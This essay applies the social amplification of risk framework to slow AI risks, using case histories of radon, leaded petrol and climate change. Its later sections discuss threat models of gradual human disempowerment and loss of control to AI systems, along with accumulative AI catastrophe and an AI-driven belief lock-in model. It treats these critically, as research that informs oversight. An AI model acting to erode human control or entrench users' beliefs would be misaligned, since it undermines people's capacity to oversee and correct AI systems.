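# Which AI Risks Are Likely to Be Socially Attenuated Rather Than Amplified

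## How societies come to neglect some risks and dwell on others

Social attenuation of risk occurs when people, media and institutions weaken the signals about a hazard, so that the response falls short of what expert assessment would call for. In social amplification, they strengthen those signals, and the response goes further than experts would advise. Researchers at Clark University and at Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, introduced this framework in 1988, chiefly with nuclear power and toxic chemicals in mind. It applies just as well to artificial intelligence, where some dangers appear as incidents that newspapers can report and others build up gradually, without any distinct event.

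Three slow AI risks are the main candidates for neglect. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and judgement in them. Diffuse epistemic harm consists of small losses in the accuracy, independence or variety of beliefs, spread over very many people. Value drift is a gradual, unplanned change in the values that people hold or that AI systems act on. We need evidence to tell whether the public and its institutions really overlook these risks, but it helps to know first how any risk gains or loses attention.

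### From a risk event to its ripples

Technical risk analysis usually multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths counts the same as the certainty of one death. Society doesn't weigh them equally, because people also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, whether it is familiar and whether it could turn into a catastrophe. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) traces the path from hazard to public reaction to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes produce enormous reactions.

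The process begins with a risk event, which can be an accident, a routine release, the discovery of a polluted site or a report that people have been breathing something harmful. Most such events happen at a particular time and place. Each produces signals, or pieces of information about the hazard, which reach people through their own experience or someone else's account. Experience can raise concern, as living through a flood does, or lower it, as driving tends to do.

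Information about an event reaches the wider public through amplification stations. A station is any person or body that receives, alters and passes on information about a risk, such as the scientist who assesses it, a regulator, a newspaper, a campaign group or a friend. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) adds social media, where a platform's algorithms promote some material and make the rest less visible.

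The amplification metaphor comes from communications theory, in which a transmitter decodes a message, strengthens some parts, drops others and sends on what amounts to a new message. In a news story about a regulator's measurement of a factory's emissions, the quantity emitted per day is a fact, the claim that it threatens health is an inference, the judgement that it exceeds the allowable level is an evaluation, and a phrase like "big business" adds a symbol. Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or deleting symbols might well be the most powerful single way to amplify or attenuate a message.

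Whoever occupies a station goes through roughly the same steps, and a signal can weaken at any of them. People first filter what arrives, since nobody can process more than a fraction of it. They then decode the signal and draw inferences from it, often by mental shortcuts such as judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Next, they draw on their values to work out what the information implies for policy, and they check their views against those of friends and colleagues. Finally, they form an intention to tolerate the risk or do something about it, and act accordingly.

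"The Social Amplification of Risk" (1988) argues that public concern about a risk can be amplified by a large volume of information, open dispute among experts, dramatic presentation and the associations that particular words carry. It also emphasizes signal value, meaning what an event seems to portend. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone thinks they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause far more, if people take it as evidence that nobody understands the system or has it under control. A risk will therefore tend to fade from attention if it gets little coverage, provokes no public dispute, offers nothing to film and produces no event that looks like a warning of worse to come.

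Responses to a risk have consequences of their own, which "The Social Amplification of Risk" compares to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers at first celebrated. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than a quarter. Other consequences include lawsuits, higher insurance costs, new regulation and lasting distrust of whoever managed the risk. Attenuation also has secondary effects, but they are harder to see because they consist largely of protective measures that nobody takes.

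### Three Mile Island and the quiet hazards

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania partially melted down. It was the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. Yet the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable health effects on workers or the public, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Kasperson and colleagues also thought the release was unlikely to kill anyone.

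The social consequences were much larger. The accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors around the world and stronger opposition to nuclear power. The authors suspected that it had also raised fears about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. Some of the reaction may even have added physical danger, because operators worldwide began shutting down and restarting their reactors more often for safety checks, and these are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

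The paper contrasts this with four hazards that drew relatively little public interest: radon gas inside houses, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins (highly carcinogenic mould toxins) in peanut butter. All four were significant and well documented at the time. The contrast is more an illustration than a measurement, because the paper selects its cases and gives no figures for the deaths or the attention on either side. It does establish that the public reaction to a hazard can be larger or smaller than the direct harm would lead one to expect.

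People can have good reasons both to amplify risks and to attenuate them. The authors thought amplification could correct conventional analysis, which leaves out indirect costs that people rightly care about. They also called attenuation indispensable, since nobody could get through a day while attending to every danger in it. But they objected that attenuation can go too far and leave a serious hazard without a response.

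The weakening can also start inside the risk assessment, before the press or the public hears about the risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency took a series of actions on ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were then intensely worried about contamination of food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure. Its staff knew that emissions from leaded petrol were another significant source, but politicians, journalists and the public were told from the start only about a cancer risk in food and water, not in the air.

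If public mood can influence which hazards experts examine, experts may overlook a hazard for the same reasons journalists do. That would make it hard to use expert assessment as a fixed baseline for judging which risks society neglects.

### Attenuated compared with what?

Kasperson and colleagues held that the flow of information and the public's response help determine what a risk is, and denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. They are partly right. People who refuse a vaccine because of what they have heard raise the chance of illness for themselves and those around them, so what people say about the vaccine changes the hazard. But calling a risk attenuated implies a comparison with some standard. Kasperson and colleagues themselves wrote of "underestimation and underresponse", which makes little sense unless some estimate and some response would have been adequate.

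In practice, expert judgement has always been the standard for deciding whether a risk is attenuated. Kasperson and colleagues' 2022 account explicitly describes attenuation as happening to hazards that experts judge relatively serious but that receive relatively little attention from society. Zinn and Taylor-Gooby, in *Risk as an Interdisciplinary Research Area*, accordingly find an implicit realism in the framework, a belief that objective risks exist apart from people's perceptions, regardless of what its authors said about truth.

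The James Hutton Institute's blog essay *It was like the Titanic* points out that the framework has no scale for judging whether a risk gets too much or too little attention. Two early critics, Steve Rayner and Arie Rip, raised this problem almost at once. A researcher can count how often the word "Zika" appears on Twitter, but the count doesn't show how many mentions would have been appropriate. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) notes continuing complaints that the field lacks clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has taken place.

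The experts may also be wrong, as Busby and Onggo (2012) stress in *Managing the social amplification of risk*. Zinn and Taylor-Gooby describe how government scientists advised sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, about radioactive contamination after the Chernobyl disaster. The scientists failed to predict its course, partly because they did not understand the local land or how sheep behave, and the farmers suffered ruinous losses. Anyone who took the official estimate as correct would have classed the farmers' scepticism as an error.

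One solution is to drop the baseline altogether. *Social risk amplification as an attribution* (Busby and Duckett, 2012) treats amplification as something people accuse one another of when they try to explain why others react differently. "Crying wolf" and "scare-mongering" are everyday versions of the accusation. The idea draws on fieldwork, which Busby and Onggo also report, in which sixty people in focus groups and thirteen in interviews discussed diseases that pass from animals to humans. Participants included livestock farmers, mothers of young children, virologists and food safety officials. The researchers found no evidence that anyone corrected their first impressions against authoritative statements, although they had expected lay people to do so. People kept their own view and explained everyone else's as exaggerated or complacent. When Busby and Onggo built this habit into a computer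 simulation of two interacting groups, the groups' views of the risk moved considerably further apart.

The James Hutton Institute essay observes that saying a danger is being overlooked is a way of demanding more action on it. This is a reason for caution about AI, because people who say an AI risk is neglected usually want something done about it. Some of their claims are surely correct, though, and treating every one as an accusation would leave no way to ask which. Busby and Onggo themselves grant that large gaps between groups' beliefs matter whether or not anyone can yet tell who will turn out to be right.

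Judging whether a risk is attenuated therefore still requires an expert baseline, which is the expert estimate of the risk against which public or official attention is compared. But that estimate comes from particular experts at a particular date, and it can be wrong. This hardly matters for smoking, because the evidence was so strong. Where experts disagree, a risk is attenuated only relative to the estimate chosen, and anyone who calls it attenuated should name that estimate.

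### A framework that predicts little

Another criticism of the framework is that it has "proved to have weak predictive ability", as Zinn and Taylor-Gooby put it. They also report the charge that it is no theory at all because it yields no testable hypotheses, but add that this charge may miss the point. The 1988 paper offered a "fledgling conceptual framework" for organising research from several disciplines, and left open whether a theory with predictive power would eventually develop from it. More than three decades later, Kasperson and colleagues still describe it as a framework and not a theory.

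The reply is fair, but it concedes a good deal. In a study of the US opioid crisis by Cantor and colleagues, summarised in the 2022 account, the framework's users valued it as an aid for organising history. It helped them understand why the public response stayed muted before 2011 while the warning signals grew. But it gave them no way to judge whether society's response had been appropriate, and it offered little on the economic incentives involved. Most of the research also concerns amplification, so attenuation, the half of the framework that matters most for neglected risks, has been studied less. The framework cannot by itself predict which of the three slow AI risks society will ignore. It supplies a vocabulary and a list of places to look, but the evidence has to come from other sources.

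### Four places where attention can fall short

From here on, a risk counts as attenuated when attention to it falls below the expert baseline. Attention here covers four things, and any of them may fall short. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a risk. Priority is how high they rank it among everything else that needs action. Personal behaviour is what they do about it in their own lives, and official response is what governments and regulators do.

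The four sometimes move together, but not always. In Germany, road deaths fell from close to 22,000 in 1972 to 3,059 in 2019, although people drove about 2.6 times as far. From such successes, Renn concludes in *The Systemic Risk Perspective* (2022) that awareness, rules and behaviour have to advance together. Climate change is Renn's example of a risk where they have not. People can be fully aware of it, Renn argues, and still not treat it seriously enough to reduce it. Pia-Johanna Schweizer, who has studied the same problem with Renn, gives two reasons in the Research Institute for Sustainability's *Why Systemic Risks Are Often Underestimated* (2021): people doubt that their own actions make a difference while everyone else carries on as before, and they suspect that it is too late anyway. People can think this way and still be worried, so a survey that finds widespread concern about a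 risk cannot show, on its own, that the risk has escaped attenuation.

A risk can lose priority for reasons unrelated to the risk itself. Bryce and colleagues examined 271,854 US news articles from 2000 to 2021 and found that coverage of COVID-19 attenuated news about other risks. A reader in 2020 might have worried about an older danger as much as in 2019 and still ranked it well below the pandemic.

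One hazard can provoke too much response from some people and too little from others. Staff at a government agency told Busby and Onggo that they had to persuade farmers who were underplaying the risk of animal disease to take proper precautions, while also calming consumers who were exaggerating it and boycotting farm products. The two errors might have cancelled out in an average over the whole population, but that would not have made the farms any safer.

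## Case studies of hazards that were neglected for years

Roger and Jeanne Kasperson, who helped develop the 1988 framework, used the term "hidden hazards" for dangers that grow unnoticed or unattended until they have done serious harm. In their chapter "Hidden Hazards," in Mayo and Hollander's *Acceptable Evidence* (1991), they asked how this could happen in a country whose newspapers seemed to report a new threat every week.

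In these cases, the "hidden" hazards were usually already known. Asbestos spread through American workplaces and schools decades after doctors learned that it damages the lungs. The press overlooked the Sahel famine of 1983–84 until millions were starving. Smoking killed millions of Americans while Congress set up a $10 billion programme to clean up toxic waste.

The Kaspersons distinguished five types of hidden hazard:

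- **Global elusive hazards** build up slowly and do their damage after long delays and over wide areas, so people struggle to connect the harm with its cause.
- **Ideological hazards** escape notice because a society's values lead people to play down the harm or play up the benefits.
- **Marginal hazards** fall on people at the edges of a society or economy, where those at the centre don't see them. The Sahel famine fits here.
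- **Amplified hazards** have secondary effects that conventional risk assessment leaves out.
- **Value-threatening hazards** change institutions, ways of life and basic values faster than a society can organise a response.

A hazard can belong to several types at once, and the scheme does not predict which hazards people will neglect. It does help identify what to look for in a case history. People neglected the three hazards below for quite different reasons.

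### Radon in the home

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock and soil and collects inside buildings. In 1879 two German doctors reported that lung cancer was killing miners at Schneeberg in Saxony. By the 1950s researchers had linked lung cancer in uranium miners to radon and the particles it decays into, and Swedish scientists were measuring the gas in ordinary houses. Yet few Americans heard that radon was a danger in homes until nearly thirty years later.

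In December 1984 Stanley Watras, an engineer at the Limerick nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, kept setting off the plant's radiation alarms. The reactor had not yet begun generating power, and investigators traced the contamination to his house, where the radon level was nearly 700 times the level at which the US Environmental Protection Agency now advises homeowners to act. By the end of 1988 the agency and the Surgeon General had urged most American households to test for radon, and Congress had passed a law on it. The agency later estimated that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, mostly among current and former smokers.

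Radon does far more harm than anyone attributes to Three Mile Island, which is within a hundred miles of Limerick. *Risk and Crisis Communication about Invisible Hazards* (Skotnes, Hansen and Krøvel, 2021) points out that nobody can see, smell or taste radon, so people depend entirely on what others tell them. It also cites Roger Kasperson's observation that people tend to underrate radiation from natural and medical sources, while radiation from nuclear plants may be amplified. Houses had no radon detectors, and the gas in Watras's home came to light because he set off the radiation detectors at the door of the nuclear plant where he worked.

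Many people who learn that their own homes have high radon levels, and what that means for their health, still don't fix the problem, according to work by Hevey that Skotnes and colleagues describe. An earlier study by Weinstein and colleagues found that people in a high-risk part of the United States who had not tested their homes underestimated their own risk. Some of this inaction may be reasonable, since a slightly raised level adds little risk for one household and repairs cost money, but it is harder to defend at high levels. Kasperson and colleagues still gave radon as an example of an attenuated hazard in 2022, more than three decades after the official response began.

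Officials who deal with such hazards may also be better prepared for a sudden event than for a slow exposure. Skotnes and colleagues studied Norwegian municipalities that had found invisible hazards, including radon in a kindergarten and a school. An earlier project on radon in five municipalities showed that several had plans for communicating in a crisis but no routines for informing people beforehand.

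### Leaded petrol

Radon had no manufacturer. Leaded petrol did, and its makers spent decades disputing the evidence against it.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, and New York City banned its sale. The following May, the Surgeon General held a public conference on the subject, where Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger.

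A government committee examined about 250 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in 1926 that it had no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline. It had worked for only a few months, and it asked for more research because the harm might take longer to appear. The government did little of that research. Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive, was the leading authority for the next four decades. He held that some lead in the body was natural and harmless, and that anyone who thought otherwise had to prove it. The geochemist Clair Patterson disputed this in 1965, arguing that industrial pollution had raised the lead in Americans' bodies to about a hundred times its natural level.

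The eventual move away from leaded petrol owed a lot to efforts to reduce smog. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to their 1975 models to meet new limits on smog-forming exhaust, and the new cars needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins the converters. Stronger evidence on health followed in 1979, when Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests. National surveys also showed that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had taken in enough lead as small children to exceed five micrograms per decilitre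 of blood, then the threshold for official concern.

Very little of this depended on secrecy. Lyytimäki, Assmuth and Hildén (2011), in *Unrecognized, concealed, or forgotten*, classify missing risk information by whether access is restricted and whether the loss is deliberate or accidental. Their example of deliberate non-disclosure is the tobacco industry's effort to influence what people knew about smoking. Henderson's warning, however, was public from the day of the conference, so it fits better with another process they describe, in which research takes so long that public interest and political pressure fade before it produces an answer. They also note that concealing an issue can backfire, as it did in European scandals over dioxins and mad cow disease, because the cover-up makes people remember it.

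Organised doubt avoids that danger because a company that asks for more research appears responsible. It also complicates the framework's claim that open dispute among experts amplifies concern. Dispute may well alarm people about a technology they already distrust. But when a product is in daily use and its critics bear the burden of proof, dispute gives regulators a reason to wait while the product stays on sale.

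### Global warming and the sense of normal weather

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the planet. Scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson about this warming in 1965. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. By then, scientists at the oil company Exxon were starting to make projections that proved about as accurate as those of academics, but the company spent years stressing the uncertainty in public.

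Climate change gained wide attention in the hot, dry American summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that warming had begun. Governments signed a climate convention four years later, but in 2024 the world emitted over 60 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990. The World Health Organization expects climate change to cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress alone. The risk is now widely known, so the remaining attenuation is in how much priority people give it and how they respond.

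Olson and Rejeski (2018), in *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy*, attribute much of the delay in acting on climate change to its slow pace. Warming averaged just 0.13 °C a decade over the fifty years they cite, though it has since sped up to more than 0.2 °C. Such a trend offers little of the conflict, novelty, famous people or sudden loss of life that reporters look for. US political appointees stay in office for about two years on average, so they have little reason to work on a problem that unfolds over generations. The costs of acting also come before the benefits. According to the European Environment Agency, the Stern review estimated that stabilising greenhouse gases would cost about 1 per cent of world output a year, while unabated warming would cost 5 per cent or, on a broader count, as much as 20 per cent.

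Attention can also fade after a problem becomes well known. Olson and Rejeski cite the political scientist Anthony Downs, who described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972. In this cycle, experts worry about a problem before the public does. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and sets off a burst of confidence that society can fix the problem. People gradually lose interest as they discover what the fix would cost, and news coverage shifts to other issues.

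Olson and Rejeski make the more ambitious claim that human brains evolved to deal with sudden, visible and intentional threats and cannot easily respond to slow ones. This is probably partly true, but it does little to explain when people act on a slow threat. People had the same brains in 1926, when they let leaded petrol back on the market, and in the 1970s, when they began to remove it. Incentives and institutions changed in between, and they better explain the timing.

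Slow change can also go unnoticed without any lobbying. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly noticed that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so missed much of the long decline. He called this tendency to judge the present against recent experience the shifting baseline syndrome.

Moore and colleagues (2019) studied how people get used to unusual temperatures, using more than two billion posts by Twitter users in the United States. They compared how often people in each county posted about the weather with how unusual the temperature was for that place and time of year. People at first posted more when the temperature was unusual. When similar temperatures recurred year after year, they stopped remarking on them, and their idea of normal weather adjusted over about five years.

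Suppose the climate warms steadily by 0.2 °C a decade and people compare each year with the weather five years earlier. The difference they notice will always be about 0.1 °C, even after fifty years, when the climate has warmed by a full degree.

The researchers also measured the mood of the posts and found no such adjustment. Extreme temperatures kept making people's language more negative even after people had stopped mentioning the weather. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* treats this as a sign that people are not adapting, and says that suicides and emergency department visits also suggest this. So people can stop talking about a harm while it continues to affect them.

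The result is limited evidence for shifting baselines in general. Twitter users are not a cross-section of the public, and a person who doesn't post about a warm February may still believe that the climate is changing. Weather is also a favourable case to study, because everyone can feel it and there are temperature records for comparison. Without such records, researchers would find it much harder to tell whether a baseline had shifted.

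### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

One objection to histories of neglect is that societies also overreact and that warnings often prove wrong. The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection, *Late lessons from early warnings*, contained only hazards on which people had failed to act in time. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precautionary action had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases themselves for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their contribution to the second volume in 2013.

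They searched the literature and websites, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had described as overregulation or a false alarm. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. They judged the evidence by reviews from international bodies where these existed, then by national reviews, and by journal articles if there were neither.

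Only four of the 88 passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, to return. It did not.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. About 40 million people had the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths.
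- From 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which officials wrongly believed to cause cancer in humans.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. One was acid rain. A federal programme found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern states, although critics had said it did little or no harm in America. The evidence was too uncertain to settle another third. The rest included alarms that had led to no regulation, cases where the critics had considered only one of several harms, and cases where reducing one risk would have increased another.

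Secondary accounts have misreported this result. The agency looked at 88 alleged false alarms, many of which were neither slow-moving nor environmental. Olson and Rejeski describe them as 88 slow-moving environmental problems and write that the agency found 84 to be clear policy failures, in which inaction had let the problem grow. Some of those 84 were not failures. They include the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, where health agencies rightly kept recommending the vaccine, and nitrites in cured meat, which Hansen and Tickner praise as a case of sensible risk management.

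Four out of 88 does not measure how often warnings prove false, because the list contains only cases that critics had already singled out, most of them taken from a handful of sources. The definition also excludes any scare that the authorities ignored. British parents' fears about the vaccine reduced vaccination for a time, and most people would call that a harmful false alarm, but it does not count as one under this definition. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. They may be right, but they did not search for false negatives in the same way or apply the same test to them, so their review cannot establish the ratio.

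The review does support the narrower conclusion that an accusation of scaremongering is weak evidence that a hazard is harmless. Hansen and Tickner suggest that some of the accusations came from a deliberate strategy. They cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists, media experts and politicians in advance, to call on if anyone linked their products to a hazard.

By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had deferred 122 and cancelled nine of the 191 nuclear plants they had planned or begun, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. This complicates the usual story, put forward by critics, that nuclear power was a victim of public fear after the accident. What looks like amplification may partly be the effect of economic conditions, and the same caution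 applies to cases that look like attenuation.

### Features that favour neglect

Six features recur in these histories, though not all of them appear in every case.

| Feature | Indoor radon | Leaded petrol | Global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single event | Yes, until the Limerick alarms of 1984 | Only after the refinery deaths of 1924 | Largely; heatwaves and droughts draw attention for a while |
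| Delayed harm | Yes, cancer after years of exposure | Yes, for the public | Yes, over decades |
| No identifiable culprit | Yes | No | Partly; almost everyone contributes |
| Benefits enjoyed at once | Weak; inaction saves money and trouble | Yes, smoother engines | Yes, cheap energy |
| Scattered or weak victims | Yes, individual households | Yes, above all children | Yes, above all poor countries and future generations |
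| Organised doubt | Little | Yes | Yes |

Delayed harm and scattered victims appear in all three columns, but a missing culprit and organised doubt tend not to occur together. Nobody made radon, so campaigners had no company to blame and no company had much to gain by denying the danger. The features are therefore better understood as separate ways in which attention can fail than as items to add up into a score for how neglected a hazard will be.

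Hazards with these features are not always neglected. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. The expected harm was delayed and spread over the whole world, the products were useful, and manufacturers disputed the science. Even so, in 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier helped, as did the prospect of substitutes. Olson and Rejeski list ozone depletion among the problems that emerged quickly, so people may be judging which threats were "slow" partly by how long the response took.

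All the evidence from case histories has a selection problem. Historians choose hazards they already know were serious and neglected, then look for what those hazards had in common. They rarely ask how often the same features accompany hazards that drew a prompt response, or changes that did no harm. For example, in 1981 researchers reported a link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, which Hansen and Tickner list among the alarms that led to no regulation. If the link had been real, the harm would have been delayed and spread over millions of people who enjoyed coffee every morning, with no single event to alert them. Later studies did not support the link, so officials were right not to act.

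## The argument that slow AI risks will go unnoticed, and its critics

The features of neglected hazards show how people could overlook a danger, but not that the danger is real. Most of the harm from slow AI risks lies in the future, so anyone who thinks these risks are serious has to argue largely from theory. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the best-known such argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which examines what keeps modern institutions working for ordinary people. Votes and consumer choice are part of the answer, and so is the institutions' need for people. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and religions survive only if people pass them on.

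The rest of the argument follows from that dependence:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they run on human labour and thought.
2. AI can increasingly supply both. Organisations that refuse to replace people lose out to competitors that do.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to look after them.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers lobby for laws that make it easier, and a culture full of AI-made material may teach people to welcome the change.

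This could happen without anyone seizing power or any AI system wanting it. Rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil or minerals, lend the argument some support because they depend less on their citizens' taxes and are often less accountable to them. But there are exceptions, such as Norway, which was a settled democracy before it found oil and remained one. Democracies that adopt AI will also start with courts, elections and a free press, and the argument doesn't establish how long those would last once people were no longer economically necessary.

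### Richer, but with less say

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to notice and stop this partly because they might be getting richer. In what they call relative disempowerment, human incomes rise while the share of the economy that people control falls.

Suppose people control 90 per cent of an economy's income, and the economy grows by 10 per cent a year while their income grows by only 4 per cent. After twenty years their income has more than doubled, but their share has fallen to about 29 per cent. Anyone who compared each year's income with the previous year's would have seen an improvement every time. This is a shifting baseline that is harder than usual to notice, because the figure people naturally watch is rising.

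The alternative is absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a version of this, in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to survive. People would notice that, so the argument that slow risks will go unnoticed applies mainly to disempowerment in which people stay prosperous, or to a prosperous period before they become poor.

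Income is also only a rough guide to influence. People who owned stock in AI companies could keep their share of the economy without working, as landlords and pensioners do now. But they would then depend on the state to keep enforcing property rights, or to keep taxing AI companies and passing on the money, after it had stopped needing most of its citizens. One of the main disputes is whether the state would do this.

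Familiar institutions could also hide the loss. Parliaments might still sit, and ministers might still sign AI-drafted documents whose reasoning they could no longer assess. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions, and depending on a machine does not by itself disempower them as long as they can still change its objectives or take the job back. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The second condition is hard to observe, because a government that never tries to take a task back from its AI systems may not find out that it can't.

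The same problem arises in the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in human control might go unnoticed until commanders have already ceded their authority, and calls for a formal definition of the problem. Researchers have begun to propose indicators of human influence, but Kulveit and colleagues wrote that the thresholds beyond which it becomes critically weak still had to be identified.

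Their other reasons are more about the difficulty of stopping the process than of noticing it. A company may understand where the trend leads and still replace its staff with AI because its rivals are doing so. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the same companies may have gained influence over it. And a government with AI-run security forces would have less to fear from a revolt. All of this could happen even if people understood the risk, as with climate change, where awareness is high but the official response still falls short.

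*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) connects the two problems by treating policy myopia as an institutional mechanism that itself disempowers people. It rejects the standard account, in which officials focus on conspicuous but minor issues and neglect important ones that are less visible. The paper argues that each time a decision bypasses humans, institutions lose some of their capacity to exercise judgement, until people no longer have the expertise or standing to contest what AI systems decide. Policy myopia is plausible as a contributing cause of gradual disempowerment, but the paper calls it the primary mechanism. That claim is much harder to accept, since competition between companies could produce the same result even if officials were far-sighted.

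### Small disasters that nobody adds up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another way for danger to build up without attracting attention. In what she calls an accumulative AI catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society over time until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with a decisive catastrophe, in which a sudden event destroys humanity or ruins its prospects. The standard example of the decisive kind is a superintelligent system that turns the world's resources to a trivial goal, such as making paperclips.

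Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, criminals break into home networks through smart mirrors and refrigerators, and convincing fakes have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that have lost public trust can't organise a response.

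Most of these harms would make the news, but their combined effect would escape attention. Kasirzadeh blames this partly on a division of labour among experts. Those who study discrimination, privacy or misinformation use one set of frameworks, and those who study human extinction use another. She cites an interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his own fears from the ethical concerns of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative view is right, somebody needs to study how ethical problems could develop into existential ones.

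Society could therefore overreact to every item on Kasirzadeh's list and still underestimate the danger they pose together. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, could run to completion without a single alarming headline. Monitors would have to look for connections between reported harms in the first case and for changes that nobody reports in the second.

The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. She calls for computer simulations to examine whether the harms would compound. Past societies have absorbed wars, epidemics and financial crises in quick succession without permanent collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, but connections bring in help as well as spreading failures.

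### Beliefs that return as confirmation

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models mathematically how AI could entrench existing beliefs. Chatbots learn opinions from people, repeat them to others, and then learn from the people they have influenced. The worry is that everyone mistakes the repeated opinions for new evidence.

In their model, one AI and a group of users all estimate the same quantity. In each round, every user makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result back to them. The users treat this report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views, so they count those views twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

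The outcome depends on the size of the echo. Let *N* be the number of participants including the AI, *a* the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and *b* the weight that each user gives to the AI's. The confidence that users send out comes back to them multiplied by

(*N* − 1) × *a* × *b*.

If this product is less than 1, the echo dies away and everyone approaches the truth as new measurements accumulate. If it is greater than 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the evidence counts for less and less. The group becomes certain of a false value shaped largely by its early errors. With 100 users and one AI, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, all fifteen groups settled on a wrong answer when the product was 1.1 and approached the right one when it was 0.9.

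Nobody in the model has any reason to feel uneasy, because agreement and confidence both increase and an adviser that seems independent keeps confirming what people think. But the users in the model never talk to each other and never realize that the AI is learning from them. Real people check facts, and AI systems can learn from sources other than human opinion. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both points and leave open how far they would counteract the echo. They also note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group gets larger, so having millions of users doesn't automatically push the product above 1.

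They next replaced the equations with a hundred simulated people, each played by a small language model, who discussed four contentious topics from Reddit. In each round they consulted an "authority" that had compiled its view from theirs. On all four topics the group converged near one extreme. This shows that language models told to trust an authority can behave as the theory predicts. The result is a much weaker guide to how people behave, especially as the simulated ones never received any new evidence about the topic.

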